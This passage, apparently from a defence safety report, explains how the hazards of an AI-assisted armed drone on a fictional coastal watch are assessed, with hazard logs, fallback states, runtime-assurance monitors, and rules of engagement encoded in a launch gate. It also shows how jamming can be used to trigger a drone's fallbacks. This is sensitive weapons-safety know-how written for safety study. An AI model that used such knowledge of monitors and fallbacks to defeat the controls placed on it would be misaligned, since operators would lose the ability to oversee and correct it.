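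A probability also means little without a period of exposure, as Arnold's rules state. A team could make the same hazard look remote or likely by choosing a different period. For example, if the chance of attacking the wrong boat is one in 1,000 per watch, and the watches are independent, the chance over a year of daily watches is about 31%.

### How much work the software requires

The Department of Defense accepts that this matrix does not suit software. Its standard says that nobody can base the failure probability of a single software function on historical data. Teams instead combine the severity of the mishap with the amount of control the software has, and the combination determines the "level of rigour", meaning how deeply they must analyse and test it. For software that could contribute to a death, the requirements are:

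| Control category | What the software does | Work required |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no safe opportunity for anyone or anything else to intervene | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately | The same |
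| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design; in-depth safety testing |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator, who need not act to avoid a mishap | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls hardware nor supplies safety information | None |

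If a team leaves out work that the top two categories require, it must record the software's contribution to risk as High. The programme manager then either pays for the work or asks for formal acceptance of a High risk.

The coastal watch's classifier informs a critical decision, so it seems to belong in category 3. But that category assumes several independent safeguards, and the officer's own visual check of the vessel is only partly independent because it relies on the same camera as the classifier. A strict assessor might move the classifier up to category 2, and the team would then have to analyse its code.

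Navy engineers Nagy and Sivapragasam say in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (2021), a paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, that existing methods of code analysis do not work on trained neural networks. Testing every possible input would take too long even for small networks. Their example is two invented robots that carry hazardous packages to one recipient. Near the end of the route, image recognition takes over navigation in a street where several people look like the recipient. Delivery to the wrong person counts as a catastrophic mishap.

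The engineers advise reducing the AI's autonomy until it fits category 3, which does not require code analysis. This does not make the classifier more accurate, but it is sensible if the added safeguards catch the AI's mistakes. Category 3 still requires a design analysis, however, and the engineers list what that would mean for a neural network among their open questions.

A speaker told the NDIA, an American defence industry association, in 2023 that the standard contained no guidance on AI or machine learning. According to slides from another NDIA presentation, the department has separate guidance on the level of rigour for machine learning and uses it in an online course.

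### Why failure rates fit learned components poorly

Engineers can estimate how often a fuel pump will fail because many identical pumps wear out in similar ways. A classifier's error rate depends on its inputs rather than on wear. Suppose a classifier mislabels 60% of boats that are hauling pots and 3% of all others. Its overall error rate is about 6% if one boat in 20 is hauling pots, but about 17% if one in four is. An enemy who discovers this weakness can also exploit it.

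The Naval Postgraduate School report *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022) traces the difficulty to the lack of a specification. Testers normally compare software with a written description of what it should do. Nobody writes down what every fishing boat looks like, so the training images and the training objective replace that description. If they leave out boats hauling pots, the classifier may match its data perfectly and still misclassify those boats at sea.

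Kroll and Berzins also argue that performance in real use is necessarily worse than in tests, because any dataset covers only a small part of the world. This seems too strong, since a calm, clear morning could be easier than the test conditions. But a safety case should assume some drop until records from real watches show otherwise.

They see some promise in setting limits around a learned component, so that a team can claim that whatever the component does within those limits is safe. The gate on the drone is an example. The claim would still depend on whether the limits are right and on what "safe" means.

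Mutuel's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, a 2024 briefing from the US Army's Aviation and Missile Command, describes a system in which different people assess equipment risks and operational risks. The command wants to combine these into a "composite risk" for a particular way of using the equipment. The analysis would cover operators, other systems, friendly forces and noncombatants, and the unit that receives an AI system would be responsible for monitoring it. The command has also begun adapting the severity, control and rigour criteria in its software safety rules to AI.

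On the coastal watch, a composite risk assessment would consider a doubtful label, the tired officer who is shown it and the crowded fishing ground together. Separate reviews can miss that combination. However, the briefing describes plans and gives no evidence yet that composite assessments predict accidents better.

### Unsafe control actions

Mutuel recommends supplementing the usual analyses with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that looks for dangerous commands as well as broken parts. Arnold's rules also tell teams to consider it for software and control systems. It has four steps:

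1. The team lists the losses that matter to the people affected, and the hazards that could lead to them. Mutuel's example, for a scout aircraft that the Army has since cancelled, includes noncombatants and maintenance crews among those people.
2. It draws the control structure, showing who can command what and which information comes back.
3. It looks for unsafe control actions, which are commands, or missing commands, that lead to a hazard in a particular context.
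4. It works out how each of them could happen, and why the equipment might fail to carry out a correct command.

The third step uses four standard prompts. Here they are for the command that unlocks the drone's missiles:

| How the command can be unsafe | Example from the coastal watch |
|---|---|
| Given when wrong | The officer unlocks the missiles to attack a fishing boat |
| Withheld when needed | A vessel is laying mines in front of a ferry, and the missiles stay locked |
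| Mistimed | Arden's officer unlocks the missiles at 06:59, and the launch comes after Borrin's rules take effect |
| Held too long or stopped too soon | The missiles stay unlocked after the officer has rejected the target, or lock again halfway through an approved attack |

Each answer becomes a requirement, such as "the missiles must lock within five seconds of the officer rejecting a target". Suppose the officer rejects a target during a 40-second gap in the satellite link. The command to lock does not arrive, and the missiles stay unlocked over the fishing fleet. No component has failed, because the safety case allows gaps of up to 60 seconds. An analysis of what would happen if each part broke could easily miss this.

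STPA does not produce a probability, so the team still has to estimate one before it can use the risk matrix. The results also depend heavily on who takes part, and Mutuel stresses that the team needs operators, engineers, maintainers and trainers. When the command applied STPA to its future helicopters, it found missing interfaces and new test cases. These results are encouraging, but Mutuel does not compare them with those of an older method on the same design, and calls STPA an avenue rather than a complete solution.

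### Hazards along the mission thread

A mission thread gives the team a checklist for finding hazards. Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management*, a student project at the Naval Postgraduate School, divide air and missile defence into sensing, communicating, engaging and assessing the result, and look for safety concerns in each. The six steps of the coastal watch can be treated in the same way:

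| Step | Hazard that could lead to a wrongful attack | Hazard that could leave people undefended |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Echoes from waves appear as a fast boat approaching a warship | A wooden minelayer reflects too little radar to appear |
| Identifying | A fishing boat appears as an attack craft | A captured fishing boat that is laying mines appears harmless |
| Tracking | Two boats cross, and the software swaps their labels | The software loses a minelayer among other boats |
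| Deciding | The estimate of civilian harm omits a small boat | The minelayer is so far down the ranking that the officer never sees it |
| Acting | The officer's launch command relies on a picture that is already out of date | The gate blocks a permitted attack because it has the wrong position |
| Assessing | A disabled boat appears still hostile, and the officer fires at survivors | The software reports a channel clear of mines, and a ferry enters it |

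Some hazards come from the connections between systems, even when each system meets its specification. On the coastal watch, the drone's receiver correctly reports that a vessel is not broadcasting an identity signal. The ranking software then moves the vessel up the list, because its developers had large ships in mind, for which a missing signal is suspicious. But small fishing boats off this coast carry no transmitter. Both systems work as designed, yet together they make fishermen look hostile, and testing either one alone would not reveal the problem.

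Two AI systems may also produce conflicting outputs. Cruz and colleagues give the example of an AI aid that chooses the wrong action in such a conflict, and as a result an incoming threat hits friendly forces.

The right-hand column of the table seems to belong in a safety case wherever people rely on the system for protection, although it may look like a matter of effectiveness. Cruz and colleagues include both kinds of harm. In their ship defence scenario, they trace faulty training data both to attacks on non-hostile craft and to hostile attacks that get through. If a ferry sails because the operations centre has declared the channel clear, a missed minelayer could kill its passengers. A missed chance to sink an enemy supply boat is different, since nobody was relying on the drone to stop it.

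Counting failures to act as hazards could push teams towards weapons that fire more readily, particularly if a team adds the risks of acting and of failing to act together and minimises the total. Separate entries in the log help, because the best control for a missed minelayer may be to close the channel or warn the ferry.

### An assistant for command and control

Other hazards arise from the interaction between the software and its user. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) offers a way to find them early in a project. Its example, described as an AI assistant for a command-and-control system, is software that recommends changes to the landing schedule at an invented airport. The example draws on an incident in December 2023, when an air traffic controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to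 land an aircraft earlier after it had declared a fuel emergency.

The method represents the human controller and the software as two loops, each of which observes, orients, decides and acts. The analyst marks every point where information passes between the loops and asks standard questions about each. Is the output usually acceptable? Do the errors follow a pattern? Does the same input always give the same output, and can a small change in the input greatly alter it? Does the software report how uncertain it is? Does it degrade gracefully near the edge of the conditions it was built for? The analyst also asks whether the controller is using the output as the designer intended.

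In the airport example, one failure is a recommended landing order that keeps changing. Another is a recommendation that the controller cannot understand in time. Larwood and colleagues trace the second failure to unusual inputs and to software that overreacts to small changes. They also describe two opposite reactions the controller may have after several such recommendations: ignoring the software, even when it is right, or accepting its advice without understanding it. Training that discourages one reaction could easily encourage the other.

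The coastal watch could have the same problem. If the ranking software moves a vessel to the top of the list whenever its score passes 0.80, a vessel that wavers between 0.79 and 0.81 will repeatedly move to the top and back down. One remedy is to promote a vessel at 0.80 and demote it only when its score falls below 0.70. The published example is small, and Larwood and colleagues do not test whether their questions help analysts find more hazards. But the questions take little effort to ask, and few of them appear in a conventional analysis of equipment failures.

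### Three entries from the hazard log

To choose controls, the team can follow the order of preference in the Department of Defense's standard. The first choice is to design the hazard out, followed by changing the design to reduce the risk, adding engineered safety features, and adding warnings. Procedures and training come last, and the standard advises against relying on them alone for a hazard that could kill.

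Arnold's rules go further and limit how much risk reduction a team can claim from human action. They put the probability of human error in safety-critical work at between 0.001 and 0.1, so a hazard that relies on human action as a major control can be rated no better than "occasional". On the standard's matrix, a hazard that is both occasional and potentially fatal is High. Arnold's rule is for a test site and does not bind Arden or Borrin, but it gives them a reason to question the assumption that an officer's approval makes a doubtful label safe.

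The entries below are illustrative. Their probabilities refer to 90 daily watches.

| | Misidentified fishing vessel | Outdated ROE | Lost link during tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The screen shows a fishing boat as an attack craft while the missiles are ready | The gate enforces rules that no longer bind the officer on watch | The drone follows a different boat from the one the officer approved as a target |
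| Cause | Few training pictures of boats hauling pots; ranking software that treats a missing identity signal as suspicious | The 07:00 change of rules does not reach the drone, or somebody loads an old file | The link drops while two boats cross, and the tracking software swaps them |
| Context | Darkness, small boats that stop often, and known minelaying nearby | The minutes after 07:00, with fishing boats near a minelayer | A crowded fishing ground, after target approval and before launch |
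| Consequence | A missile kills the three people on board | An attack that Borrin forbids kills a fishing crew | A missile kills the crew of the wrong boat |
| Severity and initial risk | Catastrophic, probable: High | Catastrophic, occasional: High | Catastrophic, occasional: High |
| Controls | An "unknown" label; no penalty for small boats without a signal; one minute of video before any approval | Both sets of rules on board before take-off; no launch unless the drone and the officer's screen show the same version | Approval lapses when the link drops, and the officer must identify the boat again |
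| Evidence | Night trials with local fishing boats; simulated watches with planted errors | Analysis of the version check; 50 rehearsed handovers, some with the link cut | Trials in which boats cross while the link is down |
| Residual risk | Catastrophic, occasional: High | Catastrophic, remote: Serious | Catastrophic, remote: Serious |
| Owner | Commander of the operations centre | Officer in charge of the ROE files | Commander of the drone unit |

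For the misidentified fishing boat, the risk is High both before and after the controls. The controls make the mishap less likely, but the last check is still a person looking at a picture. The accepting officers from Arden and Borrin must either formally accept a High risk or send the drone out unarmed. An unarmed drone could not attack the boat, though it could still pass the wrong label to a warship.

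The evidence for this entry should include attempts to make the classifier fail. SERC's *2025 AI4SE SE4AI Final Report* (2026), from an American systems engineering research centre, recommends that testers try to disprove safety assumptions instead of relying on average scores. In this case, testers might vary the light, the angle and the fishing gear until the label changes, then ask local fishermen how often those conditions occur.

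Even if all 50 rehearsals for the outdated ROE succeed, the true failure rate could still be nearly 6% per handover, at 95% confidence. The "remote" rating therefore has to depend mainly on the analysis of the version check, which is ordinary code that engineers can inspect. The entry also covers only outdated rules that are too permissive. If the coalition relaxed a rule overnight and the gate kept the old one, the gate could block a lawful act of defence, so that hazard needs its own entry.

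When the link is lost, a drone can satisfy a requirement and still attack the wrong boat. Directive 3000.09 forbids a drone of this kind to choose a new target when communications fail. A boat moving at 10 knots covers about 200 m in 40 seconds, which is enough for two nearby boats to change places. If the track moves to the other boat, the drone is still following the track that the officer approved, so its software has not chosen a new target. Cancelling the approval protects the fishing crew, but if the drone was following the right vessel, the delay gives a minelayer more time to drop mines.

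## How fallback states are specified

A fallback state is a predefined condition of reduced capability or risk that a system enters when a stated trigger shows that it can no longer operate as assured. For example, a drone's fallback state defines, before take-off, where the drone will fly if its satellite link drops and the officer's approval lapses, and when it may use its missiles again.

NIST's *Fail to Known State*, a definition from the US standards institute's guidance for manufacturers, gives two reasons for choosing the fallback state in advance: failing into a known safe state helps prevent injury and damage, and saved information about the system makes it easier to restart.

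### The parts of a specification

A sample requirement in VALU3S's *status report*, from a European research project, fits on one line: on detecting a vital fault, the controller must go to its fallback state within X time units. That covers the trigger and the time limit, but a drone that locked its missiles and unlocked them a second later would satisfy it. A usable specification also has to cover what the system may do in the state and how it gets out. Here is an illustrative one for the coastal watch:

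| Part | Entry for "surveillance with weapons locked" |
|---|---|
| Trigger | No valid message from the operations centre for two seconds |
| Permitted functions | Flying the planned route, avoiding other aircraft, filming and recording |
| Forbidden functions | Unlocking or launching a missile; leaving the watch area except to go home |
| Transition | The gate cancels any approval, deletes waiting weapon commands and locks the missiles |
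| Time limits | Half a second to lock the missiles; 60 seconds in this state, then return to base |
| Exit condition | A steady link for 30 seconds, and the same version of the rules on the drone and on the officer's screen |
| Who may restore normal operation | The officer on watch when the link returns, who must identify any target again |

The two-second trigger follows from an earlier requirement that the missiles lock within five seconds of the officer rejecting a target. If the link fails just as the officer presses the button, messages already on their way keep arriving for about two seconds, the drone waits two more before treating the link as lost, and locking takes half a second, for a total of 4.5 seconds. A three-second wait would break the requirement, while a much shorter wait would lock the missiles whenever the link briefly dropped.

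Commands need an expiry time as well. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) suggests a period of validity for every safety-significant command. In one example, an aircraft receives an order to fire just before it loses its link. If contact returns, the aircraft and its weapons should default to "the planned or expected state", which leaves the choice to the designers. On the coastal watch, the missiles should be locked because the boats may have moved. If the link is down at 07:00, the officer who gave the order will also no longer be in charge when contact returns.

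An emergency stop is a command to cease an action immediately, while a fallback state is a condition the system can remain in. The US Department of Defense wants unmanned systems to have an abort function that ends a firing sequence or a movement and then puts the system into a safe state, so a stop can lead to a fallback state. Designers have to list the functions that the command ends, because if "abort" cut the coastal drone's engine as well as its launch sequence, the drone would come down in the sea.

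Degraded performance means only that something works less well. If salt gets on a drone's lens, its pictures get worse and its classifier may make more mistakes, but the drone is still allowed to do everything it could do before. It enters a fallback state only if a monitor detects the problem and withdraws some function. Similarly, under draft wording in Spain and United Arab Emirates' *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026), autonomous civil ships would record operation in a degraded state and the execution of a fallback response as separate events. The International Maritime Organization adopted the code itself in May 2026, according to IMO's *Autonomous Shipping (MASS)*.

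### Why no single state is always safe

The Pentagon's guide defines a safe state as one that poses an acceptable level of risk for the current mode of operation and environment. Armed weapons are therefore unsafe during transport but count as safe during an engagement, except for the enemy. The usual fallbacks all cause trouble in some phase of a mission:

- Stopping suits a ground robot on an empty road, but a fixed-wing drone cannot stop in the air. In one of the guide's examples, an unmanned boat with a snapped steering cable went into its preset safe state and spun in circles until it ran out of fuel.
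- Returning to base requires somewhere to return to. Another of the guide's examples is an aircraft with no programmed return points, which flies on until it is out of range. An aircraft that does get home may bring back a missile that failed to release, and land it among the ground crew.
- Loitering burns fuel and makes the drone's position predictable. Over a fishing fleet, an engine failure could also drop it on somebody.
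- Handing over control helps only if the person receiving it understands the situation and has time to act. Under the guide, one operator should keep active control throughout a transfer, so that the system never has two controllers or none.
- Withholding force protects a misidentified fishing crew, but it endangers a ferry if the vessel ahead really is laying mines.

The specification therefore needs an entry for each trigger in each phase. In the illustrative table below, a missile takes about 20 seconds to reach a boat, and the drone can steer the missile into open water until the last five seconds.

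| Trigger | Flying out or home | Searching | Target approved, missile on board | Missile in flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link loss | Keep missiles locked; head home after 60 seconds | Lock missiles and keep filming; head home after 60 seconds | Cancel the approval, lock missiles and keep filming the boat | Continue only while the camera keeps an unbroken view of the boat; otherwise steer into open water |
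| Navigation loss | Use motion sensors and the radar outline of the coast to reach a landing site away from houses | Lock missiles, because the gate cannot check the distance from shore; head home by radar | Cancel the approval, lock missiles and head home by radar | Continue on the camera's view; the officer may divert the missile |
| Low classification confidence | Label the vessel "unknown" and fly on | Label it "unknown" and send video to the officer | Block the launch until the officer has identified the boat again | Alert the officer, who may divert the missile |
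| Expired authority | Keep missiles locked | Lock missiles until the next officer takes over and the rule versions match | Cancel the approval; the next officer starts afresh | Avoid this case by blocking launches in the last minute of a watch |
| Gate failure | Cut power to the missiles and head home | Cut power to the missiles and head home | Cut power to the missiles, which makes a launch impossible, and head home | Keep guiding the missile through a separate circuit, so that the officer can still divert it |

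The hardest fallback state to specify is the one for losing the link while a missile is in the air. Directive 3000.09 would allow the drone to ask the operator for further input, but it cannot do so without a link. Ending the engagement is also risky, because the missile has to come down somewhere. Throughout the missile's flight, the drone must therefore keep track of an empty patch of water where the missile can come down. If the fishing ground is too crowded to have one, the gate should have blocked the launch.

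The gate can fail in two ways. If it stops running, a simple timer can detect the loss of its regular signal and cut power to the missiles. If it keeps running but wrongly allows launches, the timer won't detect the fault. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the wider family of designs to which the gate belongs guarantees safety only if the decision module and the backup themselves execute correctly. The Pentagon's guide calls for at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent a launch alone. On the coastal drone, one could be the gate and the other a separate circuit that needs a fresh code from the operations centre.

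### Switching while recovery is still possible

Software can lock a missile almost instantly, but a moving aircraft needs room to turn or climb, so its fallback has to begin early. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

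*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the incident to introduce runtime assurance. In its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, a primary controller handles normal operation. This controller may be a pilot or a neural network, and nobody has to prove that it is always safe. A monitor watches the aircraft and, when necessary, switches control to a simpler backup that can be verified. Engineers can then replace the primary controller without verifying the safety mechanism again.

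The monitor has to distinguish states that are allowed from states that are recoverable. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles per hour is in an allowed state because it has not hit anything, but it cannot brake in time to avoid a crash. If a vehicle can slow down at a constant rate *a*, its state at speed *v* and distance *d* from the wall is recoverable only if *v*² is no greater than 2*ad*.

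One common version of the monitor repeats four steps many times a second:

1. It takes the primary controller's next command and predicts where the aircraft would be a moment later.
2. From that point, it simulates the backup manoeuvre.
3. If the simulated path breaks no limit and ends somewhere the aircraft can safely remain, such as a loiter circle, the command goes through.
4. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

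The aircraft therefore always has an escape route that worked in the last simulation. This guarantee depends on how accurately the simulation models the aircraft. For example, a drone with ice on its wings may not turn as tightly as the software predicts.

Engineers can instead calculate the recoverable region before the flight. This saves computing on board, but for complicated vehicles the calculated region is often much smaller than the real one, so the backup interrupts flights that were in no danger. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich et al., 2026) enlarges the region by letting the system choose among several backup controllers according to context. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) removes the need to verify the backup in advance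 by checking its proposals during operation. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16s, even though the controllers occasionally gave unsafe commands.

### The timing condition

For a boundary at a known distance, a simple test shows whether the fallback starts early enough:

*detection time + decision time + switching time + manoeuvre time < distance to the boundary ÷ closing speed*

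Suppose the coastal drone is 600 m from neutral airspace and flying straight toward it. The drone needs three seconds to detect the problem, one to decide, one to switch to the backup and 12 to turn parallel to the boundary, or 17 seconds in total. That is fast enough at 30 m/s, when it would reach the boundary in 20 seconds, but too slow at 40 m/s, when it would get there in 15. The limit is about 35 m/s, so a 6 m/s tailwind would make the 30 m/s flight unsafe too.

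This test is cautious in one respect, because it assumes that the drone approaches at full speed even while it turns away. But at a fixed bank angle, the radius of the turn grows with the square of the speed. A quarter turn that takes 12 seconds at 30 m/s has a radius of about 229 m, and the same bank at 40 m/s gives about 407 m. The faster drone also flies 200 m in the first five seconds, so it needs about 607 m in total but has only 600 m.

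The wider turn also takes 16 seconds instead of 12, so the whole response takes 21. To pass the test at 40 m/s, the drone must begin its response 840 m from the boundary, or 890 m if its position may be wrong by 50 m. Asking the officer first is not realistic, because even at 30 m/s there are only three seconds to spare and the link's delay takes at least two of them.

A larger margin also makes the backup take over more often, which may lead operators to switch it off. The developers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and barred the system from activating during landing or aerial refuelling. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and began to recover when they felt they had to. The developers concluded that pilots would not regard an automatic recovery as a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. One pilot thought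 that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off.

Boundaries can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe a modular system that deals with the most urgent danger first, and so might avoid the ground by flying out of its permitted area. The coastal drone could face a similar conflict if a rescue helicopter approached while the drone was flying beside neutral airspace. The specification should define which limit takes priority.

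Runtime assurance works best for limits that sensors can measure, such as height or distance from shore. A classifier's score does not measure how close a label is to being wrong the way a distance of 600 m measures how close a drone is to a boundary. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends runtime assurance to perception through cooperation between a machine-learning component and a safety component. Even so, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats runtime enforcement as a complement to testing and verification before deployment, which seems right for the coastal watch.

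### What the operator experiences

The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) includes a scenario about an operator who flies small explosive drones against armoured personnel carriers. Her newest type can track a vehicle and finish the attack without her if she enables that mode. She makes sure the mode is off when the drone is over her own troops, because both sides use similar vehicles and the software cannot tell friend from foe.

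As the carriers approach, the drone operator's video quality varies. Another operator has just tried to hit one manually and lost contact in the final approach. She enables the autonomous mode, confirms her target and flies towards it. The video cuts out several hundred metres short of the carrier. She cannot abort the attack or see whether the drone is continuing, and she does not know whether jamming, distance or a malfunction has cut the signal. She learns that the carrier is out of action only because a teammate is watching it through another drone.

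In one teaching example, an operator loses contact with her drone during an attack. In theory the drone could abort, continue, hover until contact returns or destroy itself, but she can no longer order any of these. The European Defence Agency concludes that forces must decide the recovery actions and their priorities beforehand. Operators also need to know what the drone will do if it loses sight of its target, including whether it will look for the same vehicle or a different one. The example provides no evidence of how often such attacks go wrong.

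Before any approval, the officer's screen on the coastal watch could show what the drone and the missile would do if the link failed at that moment. During a gap in contact, it could show the seconds since the last contact and the drone's expected state, marked "unconfirmed". The Pentagon's guide treats an unmanned system as unsafe until someone can verify that it is in a safe state. If the screen showed "missiles locked" only because that was the expected state, the operations centre might send a rescue boat underneath an armed drone.

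### When the enemy triggers the fallback

The agency presents autonomous guidance as an answer to jamming, which turns many remotely piloted drones into an "instant loss". The enemy has less reason to jam a drone that finishes its attack without a link. The coastal drone does not finish its attack without a link, so a minelayer's crew with a jammer could disarm it at any time.

Officials know about the problem. A 2018 presentation to the NDIA listed enemy jamming and unsafe returns to base among the safety concerns for unmanned systems. Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), counts jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure. It says that minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives, rather than never engaging targets. Neither source gives figures for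 how often enemies trigger fallbacks, but it is possible to work out what they could gain by doing so.

Under the specification above, an adversary who jams the link for just over a minute sends the drone home and may leave the coast unwatched for the rest of the morning. Normal operation resumes only after the link has been steady for 30 seconds, so a short burst of jamming every 25 seconds would keep the missiles locked indefinitely. The team could let the officer restore normal operation as soon as contact returns, but the drone would then switch back and forth between normal operation and fallback, and the officer might approve a target over a link that is about to fail.

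Sending the drone home when it loses its link is the easier flaw to fix, because the drone can still film without one. After 60 seconds without a link, it could move to a preset circuit, at a height the coalition keeps clear of other aircraft, and keep recording with its missiles locked. The safety case would need new evidence, because its operating envelope doesn't allow the link to be lost for more than 60 seconds.

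The coalition can also make jamming harder by adding a second radio on a different frequency band and navigation that does not depend on satellites. The Pentagon's guide recommends letting operators set alternative recovery points, which would make it harder for an enemy to wait along a known route home. Because jammers transmit, a patrol boat with direction-finding equipment may be able to locate one.

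A more drastic option is to let the drone attack an approved target without a link, as in the European scenario. On the coastal watch, this would bring back the danger that the tracking software confuses two boats. The enemy could also exploit this by jamming the link just as a fishing boat crosses in front of the minelayer.

The better default depends on how much harm a delay could do. If a minelayer drops a mine every two minutes, ten minutes of jamming allows five more mines, and the coalition can close the channel until it has cleared them. Nobody can undo a missile strike on a fishing crew, so locking the missiles is the better choice for this mission. Locking them could be the wrong choice for a drone that protects a warship from boats packed with explosives. At 20 m/s, a boat 2 km away arrives in 100 seconds, and a jammer could easily run that long. The safety case for that drone would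 need either a second defence that works without the link, such as the ship's own guns, or strong evidence that the drone can keep tracking the right boat by itself.

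## How rules of engagement are written for machines

The gate on the coastal drone can check a launch only against rules that software can evaluate. Officers write rules of engagement for other officers, who interpret a vague phrase using their training or ask a superior what it means. A programmer has to settle the meaning beforehand, and that choice can determine which boats the drone can attack.

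The Sanremo handbook by Cole and colleagues is a good starting point because its format, a numbered menu of rules with blanks, is already close to code. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2024) still used it to teach drafting in its ROE course. Rule 50B, for example, prohibits forces from approaching within a stated distance of a stated area, and the drafter fills in both. Every set of ROE must include rules on self-defence, protecting others, warnings and carrying weapons, even if the chosen rule is a prohibition. A simple program could check that none of them is missing.

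### From an order to a set of tests

Take Arden's order that nobody may use weapons within 5 km of the shore. The drafter first separates it into parts, with illustrative entries here:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Authority | Arden's defence ministry, in ROE message 14 |
| Actor | Arden's officer on watch, and the drone under that officer's control |
| Action | Launching a missile |
| Object | Any vessel |
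| Condition | The launch is within 5 km of the shore |
| Exceptions | None |
| Expiry | 07:00 the same day |

The condition is the difficult part. "Within 5 km" could refer to the drone, the target or the missile's path. If the drone is 4 km offshore and the boat is 8 km offshore, these readings give different answers. "The shore" might or might not include a small island, and it moves with the tide. An engineer shouldn't guess, so the question goes back to Arden's ROE staff. Suppose they decide that the limit covers the drone, the target, the missile's path and the patch of water where a diverted missile would come down, all measured from the low-tide line of the mainland and any inhabited island. The test is then:

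*deny the launch if d − e < 5 km*

Here *d* is the shortest distance from that line to any of those points, and *e* is the largest likely error in the measurement. If *e* is 50 m, the gate blocks a launch when *d* is 5.04 km.

Each test also needs a data source and an answer for when the data are missing or too old:

| Test | Data source | If the value is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Is the launch far enough from the shore? | Navigation system and stored map | Deny |
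| Is the vessel laying mines? | Camera video and the officer's entry | Give no permission |
| Does a second sensor agree? | Radar track | Give no permission |
| Is any other boat within 300 m? | Radar and camera search from the last ten seconds | Escalate (Arden) or deny (Borrin) |
| Whose rules apply? | The drone's clock and the loaded rule file | Deny |

If the radar fails, the list of nearby boats is empty, and a carelessly written test for other boats will treat that as open water. The test therefore needs three possible results, "yes", "no" and "unknown", and should return "no" only after a completed search. As a general policy, "unknown" should never satisfy a permission and should always trigger a prohibition.

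### Permission, prohibition and silence

Logicians write P(*x*) for "*x* is permitted", F(*x*) for "*x* is forbidden" and O(*x*) for "*x* is obligatory". With an arrow for "if … then", three of Arden's rules look like this:

- Permission: *the vessel is laying mines* → P(*launch*)
- Prohibition: *the launch is near the shore* → F(*launch*)
- Obligation: *there is time to warn* → O(*warn before launching*)

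Arden's and Borrin's officers need a positive grant of authority, so the encoded rules must state permission separately. They cannot use the simplest textbook version of this logic, in which "permitted" means "not forbidden". Somebody then has to choose what happens when no rule applies.

The default for launching a missile should be to deny, but a single default for every action would misrepresent the orders. The handbook's restrictive approach exempts self-defence and the ordinary freedoms of navigation and overflight. Cole and colleagues even split the default for shellfire. Crews may use indirect fire that somebody is observing unless a rule restricts it, but they need a rule before they use it unobserved. On the coastal drone, a gate that denied every unlisted action would stop the autopilot from turning away from a helicopter. The default for turning, climbing and filming should be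 to allow.

Permissions can also imply other permissions. According to the handbook, authority to use deadly force covers all lesser degrees of force that the law allows. A program that lists only the explicitly allowed actions might let an officer sink a boat but not disable its engine, so drafters have to write out the implied permissions.

Obligations are harder for a gate to enforce, because it can block a launch but cannot make an officer radio a warning. The usual solution is to make the duty a condition of launch, so that the gate allows one only after a warning has been given or the officer has recorded that there was no time for it. This doesn't work for duties that arise after an attack. For example, the handbook's model card for soldiers includes a duty to collect and care for the shipwrecked, but if soldiers fail to do this, there is no proposed action for the gate to block. A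 timer and an alarm in the operations centre would suit that duty better.

### What translates well and what needs a proxy

Some parts of ROE refer to things a computer can measure or look up. The rest refer to judgements, for which a program can only test a measurable stand-in, or proxy.

| Content | What the program tests | Encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Position against a stored boundary | Direct |
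| Time | Clock against start and end times | Direct |
| Weapon | Type against a list | Direct |
| Approval level | A valid approval from the named commander, with its period and area | Direct |
| Means of identification | Which sensors have confirmed the target | Mostly direct |
| Hostile intent | Speed, course, weapons radar, failure to answer | Proxy |
| Expected civilian harm | Estimated number of people in the blast area | Proxy |
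| "When time allows" | Seconds until the vessel could do harm | Proxy |

Even the direct entries need care. One of the handbook's identification rules requires a person to see the target and a stated number of other sources, from a list of 12, to confirm it. The list includes daylight cameras and thermal imaging as separate sources. If the coastal drone sends both pictures to the same classifier, one classifier error may count as two confirmations. Arden has to state whether infrared counts as its "one other sensor".

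Hostile intent is much harder to encode. Cole and colleagues define it as the threat of an imminent use of force, which requires both capability and intention. They list possible signs, such as aiming a weapon, closing to firing range, preparing to lay mines or ignoring a warning, but state that no checklist can settle whether hostile intent exists. A program that scores such signs is still a checklist, and it might count radio silence against a fishing boat that has no radio. Its score is therefore better used to alert an officer than to grant permission to use force, even before considering whether relying on the score would satisfy the law.

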